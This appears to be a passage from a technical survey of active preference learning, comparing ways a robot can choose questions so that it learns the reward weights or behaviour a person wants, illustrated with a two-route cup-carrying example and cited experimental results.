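| What differs | ΔΦ | Information about the weights (bits) | Information about the better route (bits) | Expected gain in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowness | (1, 0) | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Distance | (0, 1) | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Slowness against distance | (1, −1) | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.20 |

The slowness and distance questions score equally on mutual information, but the distance question is less useful here because more than half of the information it provides is about the difference between A and C. The trade-off question is the best of the three by every measure, so the choice of target matters little for this first question. The choice matters more once the remaining candidates mostly lead to the same behaviour.

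The expected value of information is usually expensive to compute, because the robot has to find the best behaviour after every possible answer to every candidate question. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, found a shortcut for systems that recommend products. They proved that the best set of options to ask about is also the best set to offer as a menu. If people never make mistakes, the argument is short:

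1. If the robot shows a set of options and then does whatever the person picks, the person gets their favourite from the set. The question is therefore worth at least as much as the menu.
2. For any question, list what the robot would do after each answer. Offering that list as a menu would work at least as well, because the person could choose from it directly.
3. No question can therefore beat the best menu, and asking about the best menu achieves the same value.

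In the example, the robot can show the person the two routes and ask which one they prefer. This raises the expected reward from 0.74 to 0.97 if people never make mistakes, and to 0.91 if β is 3. The longer journal version, *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020), reports that the result is robust to two common kinds of noise. But a robot that can also show trajectories it couldn't use in this room may do better. The trade-off question raises the expected reward to 0.94, because people make fewer mistakes when the differences are larger.

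This criterion ignores partial progress. The earlier robot gives A a probability of 0.95 and B 0.05. No single answer can make the wide route look better, so every question has a value of zero. But two surprising answers in a row to the trade-off question would make the robot switch. That question has a mutual information of 0.17 bits, so a robot that chose questions by mutual information would ask it and might discover its mistake.

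Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, also judge questions by their consequences for behaviour, but look for the worst plausible mistake. Regret is the loss from acting on the wrong weights. Their method samples sets of weights, finds the best path for each, and shows the person two of these paths. It prefers pairs where both sets of weights are plausible and following either path would cause high regret if the other set were correct. The person should also find such paths easy to tell apart, since each is much worse than the other under one set of weights.

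Wilde and colleagues illustrate why the weights can be a misleading target. They drew 3,000 random sets of weights for a driving task and planned the best path for each. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the paths clustered around a few values, even though the car could steer and accelerate continuously. Many different weights led to nearly the same driving.

Their formula needs a small correction when people make mistakes. It multiplies the two sets' probabilities by the sum of two cost ratios, each of which is 1 when the paths are the same. Suppose A and C have identical paths and a probability of 0.45 each, and B has a probability of 0.10. The pair A and B then scores higher than A and C only if its ratios sum to more than 9, so following the formula as written could mean showing the person the same path twice. Subtracting 1 from each ratio would fix this.

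### Counting only information about behaviour

The robot can also keep mutual information but apply it to something other than the weights. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to the difference between two policies. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its return is the total reward it can expect. Their method, IDRL, chooses each question as follows:

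1. Draw a reward function from the posterior and find the best policy for it. Repeat this to get a set of policies that might be optimal.
2. Pick the two policies whose difference in return is most uncertain.
3. Ask the question whose answer has the highest mutual information with that difference.

Their example is a robot that collects food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know. Both of the plausible plans collect the cherry and neither collects the pear, so the robot can choose the right plan by asking two questions, about the apple and the corn, instead of four.

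Lindner and colleagues give two reasons not to target the identity of the best policy directly. Keeping a probability for every possible policy is intractable, and it doesn't matter which policy is best if they are all about equally good. In the two-route example, someone with weights C loses only 0.07 by choosing the wrong route, while someone with weights B loses 0.70.

For a weighted sum, the difference in return is w·d, where d is the difference between the two policies' average features. If the posterior is Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ, and the answer measures w·ΔΦ with noise of variance σ², the question reduces the variance of w·d by

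(dᵀ Σ ΔΦ)² / (ΔΦᵀ Σ ΔΦ + σ²).

For the two routes, d is (0.8, −0.7). If the two weights are independent and equally uncertain, a question with ΔΦ = (0.7, 0.8) doesn't reduce the variance at all. The robot may be very unsure how the person will answer, but the answer wouldn't help it choose a route.

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer decide which differences between reward functions matter. The designer supplies a function f(w, w′) that is high when two sets of weights are equivalent for the purpose at hand. The robot then asks the question after which two random draws from its posterior should be most alike:

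score(Q) = Σ_q [average over w and w′ of P(q | Q, w) P(q | Q, w′) f(w, w′)] / P(q | Q).

Both draws come from the current distribution, so the robot doesn't need to compute a new posterior for each possible answer. With 100 samples, the robot has 10,000 pairs to compare, but it needs to calculate f only once per round.

In the two-route example, f could be 0 when two sets of weights favour the same route and −1 when they don't. The score is then minus the probability that the two draws favour different routes. This probability starts at 44%. On average, the slowness question would lower it to 34%, the distance question to 41%, and the trade-off question to 26%. Once only A and C remain, every question scores 0 and the robot can stop asking.

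Ellis and colleagues show that ordinary mutual information is a special case, in which f is the logarithm of the posterior probability of w. They note that greedy selection has a strong guarantee if the objective is adaptive submodular, but they don't prove that any of the measures they test has this property.

An October 2026 method, described in *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes*, applies the same idea to a medical decision. It uses clinicians' comparisons to decide which of two treatments suits each kind of patient. For patients with characteristics x, let Ψₓ be the probability that an outcome under the first treatment would be preferred to one under the second. The system recommends the first treatment if Ψₓ is above 0.5. It scores each question by

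average over target patients of I(Ψₓ; answer).

The clinician's trade-offs matter only where they affect this probability. If both treatments affect sleep equally, for example, there is little reason to ask the clinician how bad poor sleep is.

### How much difference the target makes

Aiming at behaviour makes the most difference when much of the uncertainty is irrelevant to the decision. In a driving simulation with comparison questions, IDRL found better policies than ordinary information gain, but the difference was small. It was much larger in two tasks where a simulated robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. The robot learned from 20 numerical ratings of short clips, and lower regret is better:

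| How the robot chose its questions | Regret, swimming robot | Regret, four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL, with policies updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, with policies updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

The other methods asked about the whole corridor. IDRL first asked about clips near the start, where its early policies stayed, and then about more distant parts as the robot learned to reach them. The rewards it learned were not necessarily more accurate overall.

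IDRL took about 40 hours per run on these tasks, compared with two to three hours for the simpler methods, because it had to keep finding new policies. A version with neural-network rewards learned faster on average across eight standard control tasks, using 1,400 simulated comparisons, but it did worse than random questions on a few of them and took about four times as long to run.

Ellis and colleagues tested their method on three problems that involve learning a reward in one setting and using it in another. In the simplest, ten of the 15 trajectory features were distributed differently in the new setting. The second used questions about one model of robot arm to learn where a different model should hold a spoon to feed a patient. The third used comments from an online forum about veterinary questions to learn a measure of writing quality for a philosophy forum. Their method beat mutual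 information in all three, by up to 85%.

These tests don't show how much of the gain came from aiming at behaviour, because the new method used examples from the setting where the robot would act, while the mutual information method used no data about that setting. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same examples.

The treatment study included such a comparison. It used records based on 2,000 patients with Parkinson's disease, 13 outcomes and a simulated clinician. One rival method received the same target patients but aimed to predict the clinician's preference for each pair of outcomes, instead of the average preference that decides the treatment. The researchers also varied how much the two treatments differed. After 80 comparisons, the mean squared errors in Ψₓ, multiplied by 1,000, were:

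| Target of the questions | Tiny difference | Mild difference | Strong difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random questions) | 2.9 | 10.6 | 24.3 |
| The whole preference rule | 1.3 | 8.7 | 18.3 |
| Preferences between target outcomes | 1.1 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| The treatment decision | 1.3 | 2.4 | 1.3 |

Knowing the target patients helped, and aiming at the decision itself helped further when the treatments differed. When the treatments were nearly identical, all three ways of choosing questions did about equally well. The advantage of aiming at the decision over predicting individual preferences also shrank with more questions, and by 150 comparisons the two methods were close at every size of difference between treatments.

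All of these results come from simulated answers. They show that a better target can reduce the number of questions needed when the answer model is right, but not whether the same would be true with real people's answers.

### When to ask about close calls

The goal can change whether near-ties are worth asking about. In *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*, Roy, Ren and Yu (2026) try to find the best AI model for each kind of prompt. People or AI judges compare two models' responses, and the system estimates how often each model wins. It samples each pair in proportion to m(1 − m), where m is the estimated probability that one model beats the other. It therefore compares two evenly matched models about 2.8 times as often as a pair in which one wins 90% of the time.

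The advice to avoid questions that people answer almost at random applies when a robot is learning one person's weights, because it treats that randomness as noise. Here the system is measuring the win rate, so finding that two models each win half the time is useful, even though no single answer was predictable.

Near-ties also take more answers to measure accurately. After 100 comparisons, the standard error of a win rate is 5 percentage points if the true rate is 50%, and 3 points if it is 90%. Sampling each pair in proportion to m(1 − m), where m is its win rate, makes these errors equal. This rule favours close pairs because the goal is equal accuracy in percentage points. Mutual information wouldn't favour either pair if the system estimates each win rate separately, because the next answer after n comparisons provides about 1/(2n ln 2) bits whatever the rate.

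The rule is less suitable for finding only the best model, because it gives two equally bad models the same priority as two equally good ones, even though neither bad model could win. Roy and colleagues suggest dropping clearly inferior models and taking into account how many comparisons each pair has already had, neither of which their current rule does.

The rule was tested by replaying existing comparisons from three collections. On MT-Bench, which has 80 questions and six models, the rankings it learned from 100 comparisons agreed with nearly 80% of recorded preferences. Rankings learned from random pairs did only slightly better than guessing. The gain was also substantial on the larger Chatbot Arena collection. On recent data about five leading models, neither method did much better than guessing after 300 comparisons. If preferences are split close to 50–50 on every pair, the rule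 samples all pairs about equally, so it has little advantage over random selection.

### Questions that show what the robot has learned

People also draw conclusions about the robot from its questions. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot that knows where to stack dishes but not how high to carry them. To learn about height, it might show one trajectory that stays low and stacks the dishes, and another that stays high and doesn't stack them. The person's answer is informative, but they may wrongly think the robot is still confused about stacking.

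Their method therefore considers what the person will infer. It summarises what the robot has learned by planning the best trajectory for each plausible set of weights, then taking the mean and standard deviation of every feature. Call this summary z. The method assumes that people expect the robot's questions to resemble it:

P(Q | z) ∝ exp(−‖(mean and standard deviation of the features in Q) − z‖²).

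Suppose the robot's planned trajectories all stack the dishes perfectly, and their heights have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. A question that shows two perfect stacks, at heights of 0.2 and 0.8, matches these statistics exactly. If the higher clip instead misses the stack by a distance of 1, the question is only 61% as likely under the model, so it gives a less accurate impression of what the robot has learned.

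The robot then chooses the question with the highest value of

I(w; answer) + λ × (probability the person gives to the true z).

The constant λ sets how much explaining matters compared with learning. As the robot learns more about the weights, the information term shrinks, so later questions mainly show what it has learned.

In an online survey, 50 people watched questions designed only to reveal the robot's knowledge, and correctly identified which features it was still unsure about. In simulation, however, the robot learned no faster from these questions than from random ones. With the combined criterion, it learned about as fast as with mutual information alone.

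Ten people then taught a real robot arm three tasks, answering eight questions per task for each method. They found the combined method's questions easier to answer and more revealing than those chosen by mutual information alone. They didn't notice a significant difference in the final behaviour, although a study this small could easily miss one.

A second study with ten new people tested whether the explanations were useful. In one task, the researchers prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. People recognised this after answering the combined method's questions, but questions chosen only for information left them unsure about every preference. In another task, people could stop whenever they thought the robot was ready. The robot had usually learned enough after two to four questions. People stopped after about six with the combined method, but with mutual information alone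 they never chose to stop and answered all 12.

This result suggests that the most informative questions don't always save people the most time. If people can't tell that the robot has finished learning, they may keep answering questions it no longer needs. The robot could also tell them what it has learned, and Habibian and colleagues suggest combining questions with language or augmented reality. Their studies didn't compare questions that reveal what the robot has learned with a spoken or written summary.

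### The case for learning the weights

The main reason to learn the weights is that the robot can use them in situations nobody planned for. Suppose the cup-carrying robot stops asking once only A and C remain, then moves to a room where the wide route is replaced by one with features (0.7, 0.8). Someone with weights A should still get the slow route, which has a reward of 1, compared with 0.70 for the new route. Someone with weights C should get the new route, which has a reward of 1.06, compared with 0.92 for the slow route. The robot doesn't know which route to take because it never learned whether the person's weights are A or C.

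IDRL aims for a good policy in one environment, so it may not be the best way to learn a reward that works elsewhere. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest extending the method to a range of environments. Sometimes people want to know the reward for its own sake. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which concerns choosing demonstrations instead of comparisons, has a separate "reward-learning objective" for that case.

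Learning the weights is also simpler, because the robot can choose its questions without planning the best behaviour for many reward functions. Methods that compare policies also depend on which policies they include. If IDRL's candidate set leaves out the best policy, the robot may never ask the questions that would reveal it.

But Wilde and colleagues point out that a good cosine score doesn't show where the robot will go wrong, because the score is the same for every situation. In their simulations, errors in the learned paths predicted behaviour in new scenarios better than the cosine score did. Tests by Ellis and colleagues also show that a robot can prepare better for a new setting if it has information about the trajectories to expect there.

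The choice therefore depends on how much the designer knows about future tasks. If the robot will only use two routes, it should ask about those. If it might work anywhere, the weights are a reasonable target. If the designer's knowledge is somewhere in between, they can list plausible situations and average the value of each question over them. With A and C equally likely, the trade-off question is worth nothing in the original room and about 0.03 in the new one. If the robot has a 10% chance of moving there, the question is worth about 0.003 per trip. If the robot will carry its owner's coffee for years, that might justify asking the owner one more question.
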